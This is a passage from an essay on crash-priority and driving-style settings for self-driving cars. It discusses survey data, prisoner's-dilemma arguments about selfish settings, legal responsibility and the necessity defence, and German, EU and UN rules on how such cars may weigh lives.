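Surveys can show which circumstances people think matter. For *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024), Habla, Kataria and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes what a car should do when a rock falls in front of it. The car could hit the rock and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill people on a pedestrian crossing. Respondents sacrificed the passengers in 78% of the choices. This fell to 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to 89% when they were children.

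Only 20% of the respondents saved the greater number every time they could. On average, they would have the car kill a single pedestrian only to save about four passengers. Beyond that first death, they valued passengers and pedestrians about equally, so they would have it kill two pedestrians to save about five passengers. The ethical knob can't reproduce this pattern, because a knob that counted one pedestrian as four passengers would require eight passengers to justify killing two pedestrians. A designer who wanted to follow Swedish opinion would therefore need a different formula as well as a different number. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, try to estimate such formulas from people's choices.

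Most of these surveys also ask about deaths that are certain, whereas real settings distribute risks. In a representative German survey that used interactive pictures of ordinary traffic, Krügel found that people would accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. The gap between the car people approve of and the car they would buy may therefore be smaller in normal driving than in the tunnel case. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of the debate, also cites a study in which people preferred a simple default, with the car staying in its lane and making an emergency stop whether or not this produced the best outcome.

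The people who would use a setting may have different preferences from the people it affects. In the Australian cliff case, 26.2% of people who already owned a level 2 car would have the car hit the bystander, compared with 12.3% of everyone else. A manufacturer that surveyed only its customers would get a more self-protective answer than a city that surveyed its residents. A popular setting can also be unacceptable. Many Moral Machine participants would spare the young before the old, but Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by age.

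A fairer test of the utility paradox would not cost much. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups and offer them all the same car at the same price. They would tell the first group that the car has a fixed crash rule, tell the second that the rule is adjustable, and not mention crashes to the third. Comparing the first two groups would show whether choice makes people more willing to buy, and comparing them with the third would show how much the subject of crashes puts people off. The answers would still be about imaginary purchases, but for everyday settings manufacturers can study real choices. Tesla, for example, could count how many drivers switch from the cautious default to Mad Max and how many later switch back.

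## Should the user, the state or nobody choose the setting?

A government can use surveys to find out which crash rule people prefer, but not to settle whether it may impose that rule on people who disagree, or whether car owners may choose a rule that puts strangers at more risk. The answers depend on who has a right to decide and on what happens when millions of people decide separately.

### The case for the user

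Millar favors personal settings because he thinks a car should act as a "proxy" for its owner's ethical outlook, as Nyholm reports. In the tunnel case, the software settles a moral question in the passenger's place, and Millar thinks it should do so by the passenger's values, not the manufacturer's. He compares this to informed consent in medicine, where a doctor explains the options and the patient decides, even if the doctor would have chosen differently. On this view, an engineer who settles the tunnel case in advance is like a doctor who makes an end-of-life decision without asking the patient.

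The analogy supports generous settings better than selfish ones. A patient may refuse a kidney transplant but may not take another patient's kidney. Similarly, consent can explain why a passenger may choose to die to save the child, but not why the passenger may choose the child's death, because the child hasn't consented. Even a generous setting is harder to justify when the owner's own children are in the car.

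Soltanzadeh and colleagues base their case on autonomy, which they understand as the authority to make decisions of practical importance to one's life and regard as part of what makes someone a person. A road network that lets users choose their settings protects this value even when a crash is unavoidable, whatever the users choose. But pedestrians have autonomy too, and a selfish setting could kill a pedestrian who had no say in it. The argument is strongest for decisions that mainly affect the person who makes them.

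It is also unclear how much autonomy a menu provides. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, distinguishes control over driving decisions from the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. Control over driving favours partial automation, in which people can still intervene. Freedom of movement favours full automation, because it would let people whose disabilities prevent them from driving travel independently. In a fully automated car, users could control the driving only indirectly, by setting preferences in advance, and Fossa doubts that this is enough.

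An ethics setting seems to reflect the user's values in some cases but not in others. Someone who thinks carefully about a crash priority at home probably expresses their values better than a driver who has half a second to turn the wheel, but a user who has never opened the menu expresses very little by leaving the setting as it is.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa add another kind of autonomy, the capacity and opportunity to influence public decisions about transport. This matters for people without a car, who can't choose the settings of the cars that drive past them but can vote for a government that limits those settings. A state rule therefore doesn't necessarily undermine autonomy.

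### Lin's objections

Lin starts with a manufacturer whose car swerves to save five people and kills one person in its new path. The manufacturer has created liability for itself, because swerving counts as killing. If the car had stayed on course, the manufacturer would only have let five people die, but critics could still blame it for not saving them when it could have. An adjustable setting seems to solve this problem by leaving the hard decision to the customer. Lin imagines that some customers would put their own lives first, others would value all lives equally, and others might tell the car to minimise their own legal liability and costs.

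One of Lin's objections is that customers might choose settings based on racist or otherwise unacceptable views. Nobody has to offer those options, but a setting can discriminate without mentioning any group. Minimising the owner's legal costs, for example, could lead a car to endanger poor people before rich ones, because damages for poor people's deaths tend to be lower. A regulator would therefore have to test what each setting does as well as read its description.

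Lin also denies that offering a choice clears the manufacturer of blame, because the company wrote the options and could foresee who would be worse off under each. If a carmaker sold a setting for ignoring red lights, few people would blame only the customers who used it. This is a good reason for companies not to rely on settings as a legal defence, but it doesn't show that users should have no choice, because a manufacturer that fixes the setting itself is at least as responsible for the result.

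### How selfish settings could make everyone less safe

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the government should take the choice away from users for their own good. As Bracanović explains, they think personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone would do better if nobody acted selfishly.

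Suppose every unavoidable crash involves one passenger in a car and two people outside it. A selfish car kills the two outsiders, and a harm-minimising car kills its passenger. Everybody is sometimes a passenger and sometimes an outsider, but the average person is an outsider twice as often as a passenger, because each crash involves two outsiders and one passenger.

The table shows the risk to one such person, Anna. A risk of 1 is her risk as a passenger if her car minimises harm.

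| | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car minimises harm | 1 | 3 |
| Anna's car is selfish | 0 | 2 |

If all cars minimise harm, Anna dies only in crashes where she is the passenger, so her risk is 1. If only her car is selfish, it protects her when she is inside and the other cars spare her when she is outside, so her risk is 0. If all cars are selfish, she is safe in her own car but other people's cars kill her when she is outside, so her risk is 2. If hers is the only car that minimises harm, she faces both dangers, so her risk is 3.

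Whatever everyone else does, Anna reduces her risk by 1 if she makes her car selfish. The same is true for everybody, so they all choose selfish settings and end up with a risk of 2 instead of 1. Anna can't prevent this by choosing an unselfish setting, because her setting doesn't affect the cars that might hit her.

Gogoll and Müller expect considerate people to switch once they realise that selfish people are taking advantage of them. In the example, if more than half of the other cars are selfish, Anna's considerate setting gives her a risk above 2. She is then worse off than if everyone were selfish.

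Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose a binding industry standard, which they sum up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They doubt that manufacturers could agree on a standard themselves, since carmakers are spread around the world and their customers might not want it. They argue that even people who care only about their own survival should want the mandate.

### Does the mandate benefit everyone?

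The argument assumes that people are equally exposed to both roles. Pan's student slides, *Autonomous cars* (2022), present Gogoll and Müller's example of three people in two cars, where each person is equally likely to be in either car. Selfish settings lead to 1.5 deaths on average, and a mandatory setting leads to 1. These numbers would follow if one person travelled alone and the other two travelled together. With selfish settings, the occupants of either car would be equally likely to die, while a mandatory harm-minimising setting would always sacrifice the person who is alone. Each person's risk of death would then fall from a half to a third.

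But some people nearly always drive alone. In this crash, the mandate would raise a solo driver's chance of death from 50% to 100%, and reduce it to zero for someone who always travels with a companion. Gogoll and Müller noticed that their rule might encourage people to share cars. They also considered whether people might pay others to ride with them for protection, but thought this highly unlikely.

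People who drive everywhere and seldom walk could also be worse off under the mandate. Suppose Anna is an outsider half as often as she is a passenger. Her risk is 0.5 if all cars are selfish and 1 if they all minimise harm, so the mandate doubles it. In the invented crash, the mandate benefits only people who are outsiders more often than passengers.

Pedestrians who never use a car gain the most from the mandate. Their risk falls to zero, and they give up nothing because they had no setting to choose, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. This weakens the claim that the mandate is in everybody's interest, but it provides a different reason for regulation, since under personal settings the people who choose the risk are often not the people who bear it. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians. If it didn't, the rule would protect people in cars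 from each other but leave out pedestrians, who need protection most.

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, object that minimising harm ignores the difference between people already involved in a crash and people who aren't. Nyholm describes a car with five passengers that is about to hit a heavy obstacle and can escape only by driving onto the pavement, where it would kill one pedestrian. Under a rule that minimises deaths, the car drives onto the pavement. Hübner and White think the pedestrian has a stronger claim to protection, so they would add constraints to the rule. Their distinction is persuasive for someone on the pavement, but less clear for a cyclist in the next lane, who is part of the traffic even though they did nothing to cause the crash.

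### How selfish are people?

The example also assumes that Anna cares only about herself. If she thinks a stranger's death is more than half as bad as her own, she won't want two strangers to die in her place. That corresponds to any setting below about 0.67 on Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob. A passenger who mildly favoured herself by choosing 0.6 would still have the car save the two outsiders, so the dilemma arises only when passengers strongly favour themselves.

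The Germans in Krügel's survey would accept some risk to benefit others, but many people become more protective when they imagine a young relative in the car. Parents may therefore be the users most determined to change the setting.

Nyholm rejects setting moral values aside and asking what self-interested people would choose. After a fatal crash, people will want to know what moral principle justified the rule. A bereaved family would take little comfort in hearing that accepting it had been in their interest before the crash. But people disagree about moral principles, and an argument from self-interest might persuade some of them to accept a common rule, though it can't persuade those whose risk the rule increases.

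Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a limit on selfishness rather than one fixed setting. If the law capped the knob at 0.6, every car in the invented crash would save the two outsiders, as under the mandate. A large enough fine or insurance surcharge for selfish settings could also remove the temptation to choose them, and an early simulation of knob users by Contissa and colleagues gave some support to this idea.

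A strict mandate might also backfire by putting people off safer cars, which is the utility paradox that Takaguchi and colleagues describe. Nyholm points out that a clever utilitarian, who wants the best overall result, might therefore recommend cars that protect their owners. Nyholm also considers a car sold with a promise of whatever buyers prefer but programmed to minimise harm in a crash, which might save lives until the deception was discovered.

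### Taxi passengers and fleets

When people ride in taxis, the company chooses the car's crash rule, so the temptation to be selfish in the prisoner's dilemma passes from the passengers to the company. Bracanović quotes an example from Bonnefon and colleagues in which two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80% of road deaths. Half of the remaining deaths are pedestrians with the first company's cars, and nine in ten are with the second's. The other deaths are passengers, so customers would flock to the second company. If 100 people would have died without these cars, 20 would still die with either company's, but 18 of them would be pedestrians with the second company's cars, compared with 10 with the first's.

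Riehle expects costs to push taxi companies the other way, because a company could manage the financial risk of a passenger's death more easily than that of a death outside the car. Both pressures are plausible, and the outcome probably depends on whether passengers learn the rule. In either case, a regulator would need to supervise only a few companies instead of millions of individual settings.

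Riehle proposes that passengers carry their moral values on a phone or similar device and tap it on a reader when they get in. This would give taxi passengers the choice that Millar wants for car owners, but it would also bring back the prisoner's dilemma. It would also be awkward for strangers sharing a ride if their values differed.

### Bracanović's case for no setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory crash settings, using arguments from Kant's ethics and from utilitarianism. The personal setting fails on Kantian grounds because it would usually be selfish and treats other people merely as means. A customer may use a delivery driver as a means of getting a pizza, since the driver agrees and earns a wage. But a passenger can't assume that the driver would agree to be run over so that the passenger's car can avoid a lorry. Utilitarians should also object, because selfish settings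 give some people's interests more weight than others' and would probably increase deaths.

A mandatory setting treats people impartially, but Bracanović argues that it takes a life-and-death decision away from the individual and gives it to the state. It also sacrifices some people to save others without asking them. To show that this problem would remain even if people made the decision instead of a machine, Bracanović imagines a committee that can freeze time before each crash and debate for as long as it likes. If the committee never consulted the people affected, it would still be using them merely as means. A referendum wouldn't help, because the majority can be wrong.

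Utilitarians can object that a mandatory setting would make people afraid. Bracanović compares it to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them so that their organs can save two or more patients each. The lottery would save lives on balance but cause terror. A mandatory setting might do the same, since anyone could happen to be where a car would sacrifice them to save others, and far more people use the roads every day than could ever be suitable donors for a group of dying patients.

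Bracanović admits that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but prefers cars with no ethics setting because they should save more lives than cars with selfish settings, without comparable moral damage. Societies already reject some ways of saving lives, such as torturing kidnappers. Many people also oppose military robots because the robots might kill civilians by mistake. Bracanović thinks people are even less likely to accept cars that would deliberately choose between innocent people in everyday traffic.

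### Are these objections convincing?

The Kantian objection to sacrificing people fits the organ lottery better than most car crashes. In the lottery, doctors need the donor's body to save the patients. When a car swerves away from two pedestrians and hits a third, the swerve would have saved the two even if the third hadn't been there. Philosophers often treat this difference as important.

A closer match is the "Microcar case", which Hölzer discusses in a review of a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. An empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small car with one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair would forbid using the passenger's car as a means of saving the pedestrians, but would allow a car to swerve to avoid greater harm.

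Philosophers still disagree, however, about why redirecting a danger should be permissible. Hölzer notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work made the trolley problem famous, later abandoned the view that a bystander may divert the trolley. The people in the car's new path also haven't consented to the risk. But a Kantian who accepts that redirecting a danger is sometimes permissible can't reject every mandatory setting just by comparing it to stealing organs.

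The argument from fear is weaker. People already know that a car might kill them because they are in the wrong place, and most still cross the road. Bracanović anticipates this reply and says that people may care more about making their own decisions than about the statistics. That may be true, but Bracanović also says that the argument is conceptual and isn't meant to establish how people would really feel. A utilitarian needs to know how people would feel, because if the mandate saved many lives and caused only mild unease, the utilitarian should support it.

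Bracanović has a better case against an advanced mandatory setting that considers people's health, profession, number of children and criminal record. The state would have to collect sensitive data about everyone and might not be able to explain the software's choices, so people could reasonably suspect corruption or discrimination. But this is an objection to profiling, and a state could require cars to minimise harm without profiling anyone.

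The claim that cars without a setting would save more lives than cars with selfish settings depends on where people are when the crash begins. Suppose a car without a setting always brakes in its lane. The table applies this and other rules to two versions of the invented crash, with one passenger and two outsiders. It includes a random choice because *Philosophical and Legal Approach to Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles* (Rafiee, Wu and Sattar, 2023) argues that a randomised system could deal with certain dilemmas.

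| Rule | Deaths if the two outsiders are ahead | Deaths if an obstacle is ahead and the two outsiders are beside the road |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 2 | 2 |
| Brake in the lane | 2 | 1 |
| Choose at random | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimise deaths | 1 | 1 |

If both versions are equally common, braking in the lane kills 1.5 people on average, so it falls between the selfish and harm-minimising rules, as Bracanović expects. But if most dilemmas begin when somebody steps in front of the car, a car without a setting will do little better than a selfish one. Choosing at random would then save more lives, though it would be hard to explain to the families of two people killed that the car could have saved them but chose at random.

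### Can nobody choose?

A car without an ethics setting still has priorities, which come from its designers or its training. Krügel argues that a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the ethical question, because the car still distributes risk between road users. Braking can also be unsafe, as Nyholm points out, if the road is slippery or heavy traffic is close behind.

Once engineers can build an ethics setting, leaving it out is a choice. Soltanzadeh and colleagues compare this to ultrasound scans in pregnancy. Before the scans existed, parents couldn't decide whether to have one, but now even parents who decline a scan have made a decision.

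Bracanović could answer that "no setting", in the narrow sense, only means no rule for choosing one human life over another. A rule that makes every car brake in its lane differs from software that counts the people on each side and selects a victim, because the braking rule doesn't compare lives. It is also easier to build, and it works even if the car can't count the people present.

However, the state would have to enforce this arrangement by forbidding settings that favor passengers and requiring a common default. Otherwise a company could attract customers by promising to protect its passengers, as in Bonnefon and colleagues' example. Users would have no more say than under any other mandate, so Bracanović's objection about autonomy would apply too. "No setting" therefore works in practice like a mandatory setting with different content. That content may still be the best available,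 but its supporters have to defend it as a rule that someone has chosen for everyone.

Paulo and Kirchmair want the public to choose the setting. According to Hölzer, they would combine moral theory with people's preferences, so that a policy has more support the more it agrees with both. They would first try to remove biased preferences, for example by letting survey respondents choose to treat everyone equally. Hölzer welcomes the aim but finds that they don't explain how to balance theory and preferences.

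The evidence can also be wrong. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of people in one experiment still preferred to save more lives when equal treatment was an option. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment. If so, a government that relied on the reported figure could impose a rule in the public's name that most of those respondents had rejected.

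### Defaults and limits

Formosa argues for mandated defaults with limited user control, drawing on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Defaults matter because many people never change them. A default also gives people a starting point when they have no idea what value to assign to a stranger's life.

Suppose that, in the invented crash, harm minimisation is the default and one user in five switches to a selfish setting. The average risk is then 1.2, compared with 1 if nobody switches and 2 if everybody does. The default keeps four-fifths of the benefit of a mandate without forcing anyone. But users who switch have a risk of 0.4, compared with 1.4 for those who keep the default. If those who keep it find this out, more of them may switch.

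A default therefore also needs a limit. The law could let users give strangers more weight than it requires, while capping the weight they give themselves.

If the ethical knob were capped at 0.6, every car would sacrifice one passenger to save two outsiders when every death is certain. In the tunnel case, with one life on each side, a passenger who chose 0.6 would survive and one who chose 0.4 would save the child. Gogoll and Müller's rule doesn't settle that case, because both options cause one death. A cap could therefore provide most of the safety they want and still leave the decision in Millar's original example to the passenger.

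It would be less fair to the child, who can't choose a setting and doesn't have a car. A government that put more weight on this could set the maximum at 0.5 and require cars to spare the person outside when the risks are equal. Users could still accept more risk than the law demands. Calculating total deaths can't settle the choice between these limits, because it is about fairness between people inside and outside cars.

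Some settings should not be available at all. Soltanzadeh and colleagues propose banning those that discriminate by race or gender. This is probably the least controversial idea in the debate, and it meets part of Lin's objection. But it is hard to define exactly which distinctions a ban should cover. Germany's law on autonomous driving forbids cars to weigh personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash, but *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that the law doesn't define "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone crossing legally.

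A ban on discriminatory settings also wouldn't stop unintended discrimination. If the sensors detect children less reliably than adults, for example, children will face more risk under every setting. Hölzer argues that policymakers must decide how much unequal treatment to accept when engineers can reduce it but not remove it.

### Do crash priorities and route preferences need the same answer?

The case for letting the user choose is much stronger for routes. A passenger who takes the scenic road mostly spends their own time and can judge at least as well as software whether the view is worth it, so scenic drives don't need a national standard. Privacy is another reason to let the user choose. Fossa mentions people who avoid certain roads to protect their privacy, and having to explain that choice to the system would defeat the purpose.

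But route choices can create a prisoner's dilemma too. If everybody's car takes the same shortcut through a residential street, the shortcut may stop saving time, and the residents still live with the traffic. Residents without cars, like pedestrians in the crash example, have no setting they could change in exchange for others changing theirs.

Users have the strongest claim to choose a setting when the harm would fall on them, and the weakest when it would fall on people who have no say. The size and permanence of the harm also matter. Residents can complain about traffic and get a routing rule changed, but a death in a crash can't be undone. The same test therefore gives different results for routes and crashes.

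Driving style is the difficult case because a single command can affect both the user's comfort and other people's safety. "Get me there quickly" could mean taking the motorway, accelerating harder or leaving less room for a cyclist. The user should be free to choose the motorway, but a regulator should decide how much room the cyclist gets, even if the car's menu puts both choices under the same name.

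## Who answers for the harm when a car follows a setting?

Suppose a car with the setting "protect the passengers" kills a cyclist. The cyclist's family may want compensation, an explanation and perhaps a criminal conviction, but the same person need not answer for all three. An insurer can pay compensation and an engineer can explain the crash without either being at fault. Blame is the hardest to assign, because the owner wasn't steering and the engineers didn't know about this particular cyclist.

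### The responsibility gap

Soltanzadeh and colleagues say a responsibility gap exists when an incident has a morally significant outcome and people could have controlled it, but nobody can bear responsibility for it. They refer to incidents rather than actions because people can also be responsible for harm they didn't intend, such as harm caused by negligence.

Their example is a society where thunderstorms are rare and lightning rods are expensive, so people agree that builders need not install them. Lightning then strikes a building and kills several people. A rod would have saved them, so the deaths were controllable. But the builders broke no rule, the people who made the rule had good evidence for it, and none of the manufacturers' lightning rods failed.

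The same could happen if a society democratically allowed companies to sell self-driving cars without considering the ethics of their design. Programmers could have prevented some of the deaths, but nobody had required them to, and users had no control over the car. Soltanzadeh and colleagues compare such deaths to those from earthquakes and snake bites.

One argument is that ethics settings would narrow the gap in responsibility, much as helmets did for cycling. Before helmets existed, nobody could do much about cyclists' risk of head injury. Now manufacturers have a duty to make helmets that work, and riders have a duty to wear them. Similarly, carmakers would have a duty to build in ethics settings, and users would be responsible for the settings they chose.

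The lightning example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the people who made the rule accepted a small risk of death to save money. It is reasonable to ask them to defend that decision, even if their defense succeeds. The example mainly shows that a death can be avoidable without being anyone's fault. A compensation fund could still help the families.

The helmet comparison is a good argument against leaving a car's priorities to chance, but not for letting users choose them. A mandatory setting would also give somebody a duty, either the manufacturer that installs it or the government that prescribes it. A law that made carmakers answer for every crash their software causes would do the same. A helmet also protects its wearer without endangering others, unlike a selfish crash setting.

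### Does the user control the crash?

Suppose someone sets their car in January to protect its passengers, and in June the car hits a cyclist. The delay alone doesn't excuse the owner, since a driver who ignores worn brakes in January is still partly to blame for a crash in June. But most drivers know what worn brakes do, while the user of a crash setting probably doesn't know how the software estimates risk or what it does when it can't determine how many people are in the road.

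The user's share of responsibility should also depend on whether the setting changed what the car did. In the earlier example of a cyclist who swerves in front of a car, a user who had picked a passenger weight of 0.6 could truthfully say that the car would have taken the same path at 0.5. A user who had picked 0.8 would bear more responsibility, because that choice put the cyclist at much greater risk. If the car had misjudged where the cyclist was, the manufacturer would probably be at fault, whatever the setting.

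To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know the setting and the car's risk estimates, and then rerun the planner with other settings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the car to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, whether it detected a collision, and which software it was running. The required records include neither the user's setting nor the car's risk estimates, so they alone would not show whether the user's choice mattered.

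Many users would never open the menu, and it would be harsh to blame them for a default the manufacturer picked. Soltanzadeh and colleagues could reply that users have a duty to choose, just as riders have a duty to wear a helmet. But that duty would be fair only if manufacturers explained the options in terms people understand.

Responsibility is easier to assign when a person is supervising. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which covers level 2 cars, drivers are always responsible for controlling the vehicle, so police can fine them for a speed that Tesla's software selected. At levels 4 and 5, the setting may be the user's only decision about the driving.

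### Could the passenger plead necessity?

Criminal law already deals with people who kill to save themselves. Contissa and colleagues compare how the law might treat a human driver, the programmer of a car with a fixed crash rule, and a passenger who uses the ethical knob. The most important defence is necessity. The details vary between countries, but it commonly requires a present danger of serious bodily harm that the accused did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid. The harm the accused does must also be proportionate to the danger.

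The table gives their view of the legal position when the car goes straight and kills the people in front of it. They assume the human driver did not help create the danger.

| Who dies if the car goes straight | Who would have died if it had swerved | Human driver | Programmer of a fixed rule | Passenger with a knob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians | One passer-by | Has a defence, because the driver let people die and did not kill | Doubtful | No defence; the car should minimise deaths whatever the setting |
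| One pedestrian | The person in the car | Necessity | Depends on the country | Necessity may apply |
| Several pedestrians | The person in the car | Necessity | No defence anywhere | Necessity may apply |

Programmers may struggle to claim necessity because they are not in danger themselves. Some legal systems may extend the defence to people who act to save someone else, but this is controversial. Contissa and colleagues cite Santoni de Sio's argument that the law does not generally let people kill an innocent person to save others. In a country that does not extend the defence, the programmer has no legally safe option in the tunnel case, because either rule means arbitrarily choosing one life over another.

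With the knob, someone whose own life is at stake again makes the decision. Contissa and colleagues therefore think that the defence of necessity might protect a passenger who chose egoistic mode, even where it would not protect a programmer who wrote the same priority into every car. They expect the knob to make it easier for manufacturers to sell self-driving cars, because they would generally have no more liability for a car with a knob than for an ordinary car.

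But a passenger who chooses a setting in advance loses the human driver's excuse of having merely let people die. Choosing in advance also threatens the necessity defence, because the passenger is not in any present danger when making the choice. Contissa and colleagues reject the excuse of omission by looking at the moment of choosing, but allow the necessity defence by looking at the moment of the crash. They could reply that the instruction takes effect only once the danger has arrived, as a living will takes effect only when the patient falls ill. This reply is reasonable if necessity depends on comparing the harms at that moment. It is weaker if the law excuses people because terror leaves them little choice, since a passenger is unlikely to be terrified when choosing a setting.

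Kirchmair warns against drawing rules for cars from cases about punishment. In 1915 the German lawyer Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could no longer stop and could choose only whom to hit. Kohler asked whether a court should punish the driver for steering into one person instead of another, and answered "certainly not". That doesn't mean a government should program every car to do the same, because a court judges what one person did under pressure, while a legislator has plenty of time and sets a rule for everybody.

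### Limits on selfishness, and who pays

Even if the defence of necessity covers a choice made at home, the choice has to be proportionate. In Contissa and colleagues' most extreme example, a passenger values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, and the car kills a pedestrian to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger. They doubt that necessity would protect that passenger. If a manufacturer sold a knob with settings more selfish than the law allows, it would be liable along with the passenger who used them. Manufacturers would therefore have a good reason to block unlawful settings instead of just warning against them.

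Proportionality is awkward to apply to a setting, because the same setting can lead to very different crashes. With the knob at 0.99, one passenger's car might kill a pedestrian to avoid a 2% risk, while another's might do so to avoid a 60% risk. The second killing looks much easier to defend, although both passengers made the same choice. A legal maximum for the setting would keep the verdict from depending on luck, because it would apply whether or not the car crashed, as speed limits do.

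A passenger who escapes conviction may still have to pay damages. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, or to cover less, because these settings make the car more likely to injure others.

The extra charge might be tiny, though. Suppose a selfish setting causes one additional death outside the car per ten million cars each year, and each death costs the insurer €2 million. That would add 20 cents per car, which would deter nobody. Even if such deaths were a hundred times as common, the extra cost would be only €20, and the insurer might save money on claims by passengers. Since low penalties left the population egoistic in the early simulation of knob users, ordinary premiums probably wouldn't solve the prisoner's dilemma. Premiums could have more influence on speed and following distance, which affect much more common crashes.

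### Germany's rules

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules for self-driving cars. Its chair was a former constitutional judge, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They agreed that cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people, and that in an unavoidable crash a car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

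They found it harder to decide whether the number of people harmed should count. Their ninth rule prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, which would mean sacrificing one person to save several. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission started from a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court on hijacked planes, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. The commission thought that programming a car might be different because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few unknown people but reduces the risk for everyone. A rule that minimises casualties could likewise be in everybody's interest, as long as it reduces every road user's risk equally.

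That condition is hard to meet because, as the prisoner's dilemma examples showed, such a rule can reduce one person's risk and increase another's.

The commission did not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but it made a possible exception for cases where several people are already in immediate danger and choosing the option that kills the fewest seemed reasonable. A car about to hit three people might then be allowed to steer so that it hits only one of them, but not to drive onto the pavement and kill somebody who was safe. The members could not fully agree on this exception and recommended further study.

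They also held that nobody has a duty to die for others, but that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge discusses a child who appears on a narrow road beside a sheer drop. He says programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should just brake as effectively as possible.

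This leaves room for a driver who would rather go over the edge. One of the commission's main worries was that a programmer, or even the state, would make a life-or-death decision that belongs to the individual. Letting the user choose the setting would partly address that worry, but not if other people were in the car.

The commission expected responsibility to shift from drivers to the manufacturers and operators of the technology. It compared crash software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. This could leave a responsibility gap, at least for blame, because nobody has to answer for the wrong the victim suffered. The commission evidently preferred this gap to holding careful manufacturers liable.

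### What the 2021 act leaves out

The German parliament turned only part of this into law. Under the 2021 act on autonomous driving, a self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The act neither generally bans offsetting lives against one another nor requires the car to save the greater number.

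A 2022 decree added a "Mercedes rule", named after the company whose safety manager had spoken of saving the person in the car. Under this rule, if the car can protect its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not give lower priority to protecting those people.

Kirchmair thinks the act leaves the hardest question unanswered. If a car must hit either five people or one, the act in effect leaves the decision to the manufacturer. Kirchmair argues that this decision should be made by law, because Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks. A state has to justify letting five people die when a car could have saved them, just as it would have to justify the death of the one. Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 neither requires nor forbids a rule that saves the greater number, but that the duty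 to protect life may well favour such a rule.

To support this, Kirchmair points out that a car usually compares probabilities of harm and does not select a person to kill. Kirchmair also argues that all road users face similar risks and don't know which group they will be in. That argument resembles the commission's vaccination argument and has the same weakness, since people's risks are not that similar.

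Kirchmair also cites a European Court of Human Rights case about a Moscow theatre siege. The court accepted the use of a dangerous gas against the hostage-takers, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. But the rescuers used the gas to save the same hostages who breathed it in, as Kirchmair acknowledges, whereas a swerve doesn't help the person in the car's new path.

Kirchmair would not let users decide either. Kirchmair argues that private individuals may make life-or-death decisions only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. Contissa and colleagues rely on the same exception to defend the passenger. They therefore disagree with Kirchmair largely about whether choosing a setting at home counts as acting in an emergency.

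### EU, UN and British rules

The EU's 2022 regulation has crash rules much like Germany's. A fully automated vehicle may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or treat people outside it as less important than people inside. The vehicle must minimise the risks to both groups, but the regulation does not specify whether this means hitting one person instead of five.

The car should also take account of how vulnerable other road users are. This may be hard to reconcile with the ban on using personal characteristics, since children are vulnerable partly because of their age. A sensible reading is that the car may keep further away from a child, whom a collision would hurt more, but may not treat the child's life as worth more than an adult's.

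The regulation leaves more room for choice in ordinary driving. Its definition of the driving task doesn't include choosing destinations and waypoints, so a passenger could still ask for the scenic route. But the car must obey speed limits and other traffic rules, which would rule out anything like Mad Max. The regulation also normally limits how sharply the car may accelerate, brake or turn if passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts. In March 2026 the European Commission added provisions for automated parking and removed limits on how many vehicles authorities could approve, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

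The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation on fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It is listed as Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of a related UN text, the Global Technical Regulation. Under that draft, the car's driving must not cause a collision, and if the car can't avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity". The draft sets no numerical requirements.

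Mitigating severity could mean causing the fewest deaths or, as Leben would prefer, sparing the worst-off person. The rule against causing a collision might also discourage swerving, because a car that swerves into a passer-by has arguably caused that collision, while a car that brakes and still hits someone who stepped in front of it may not have.

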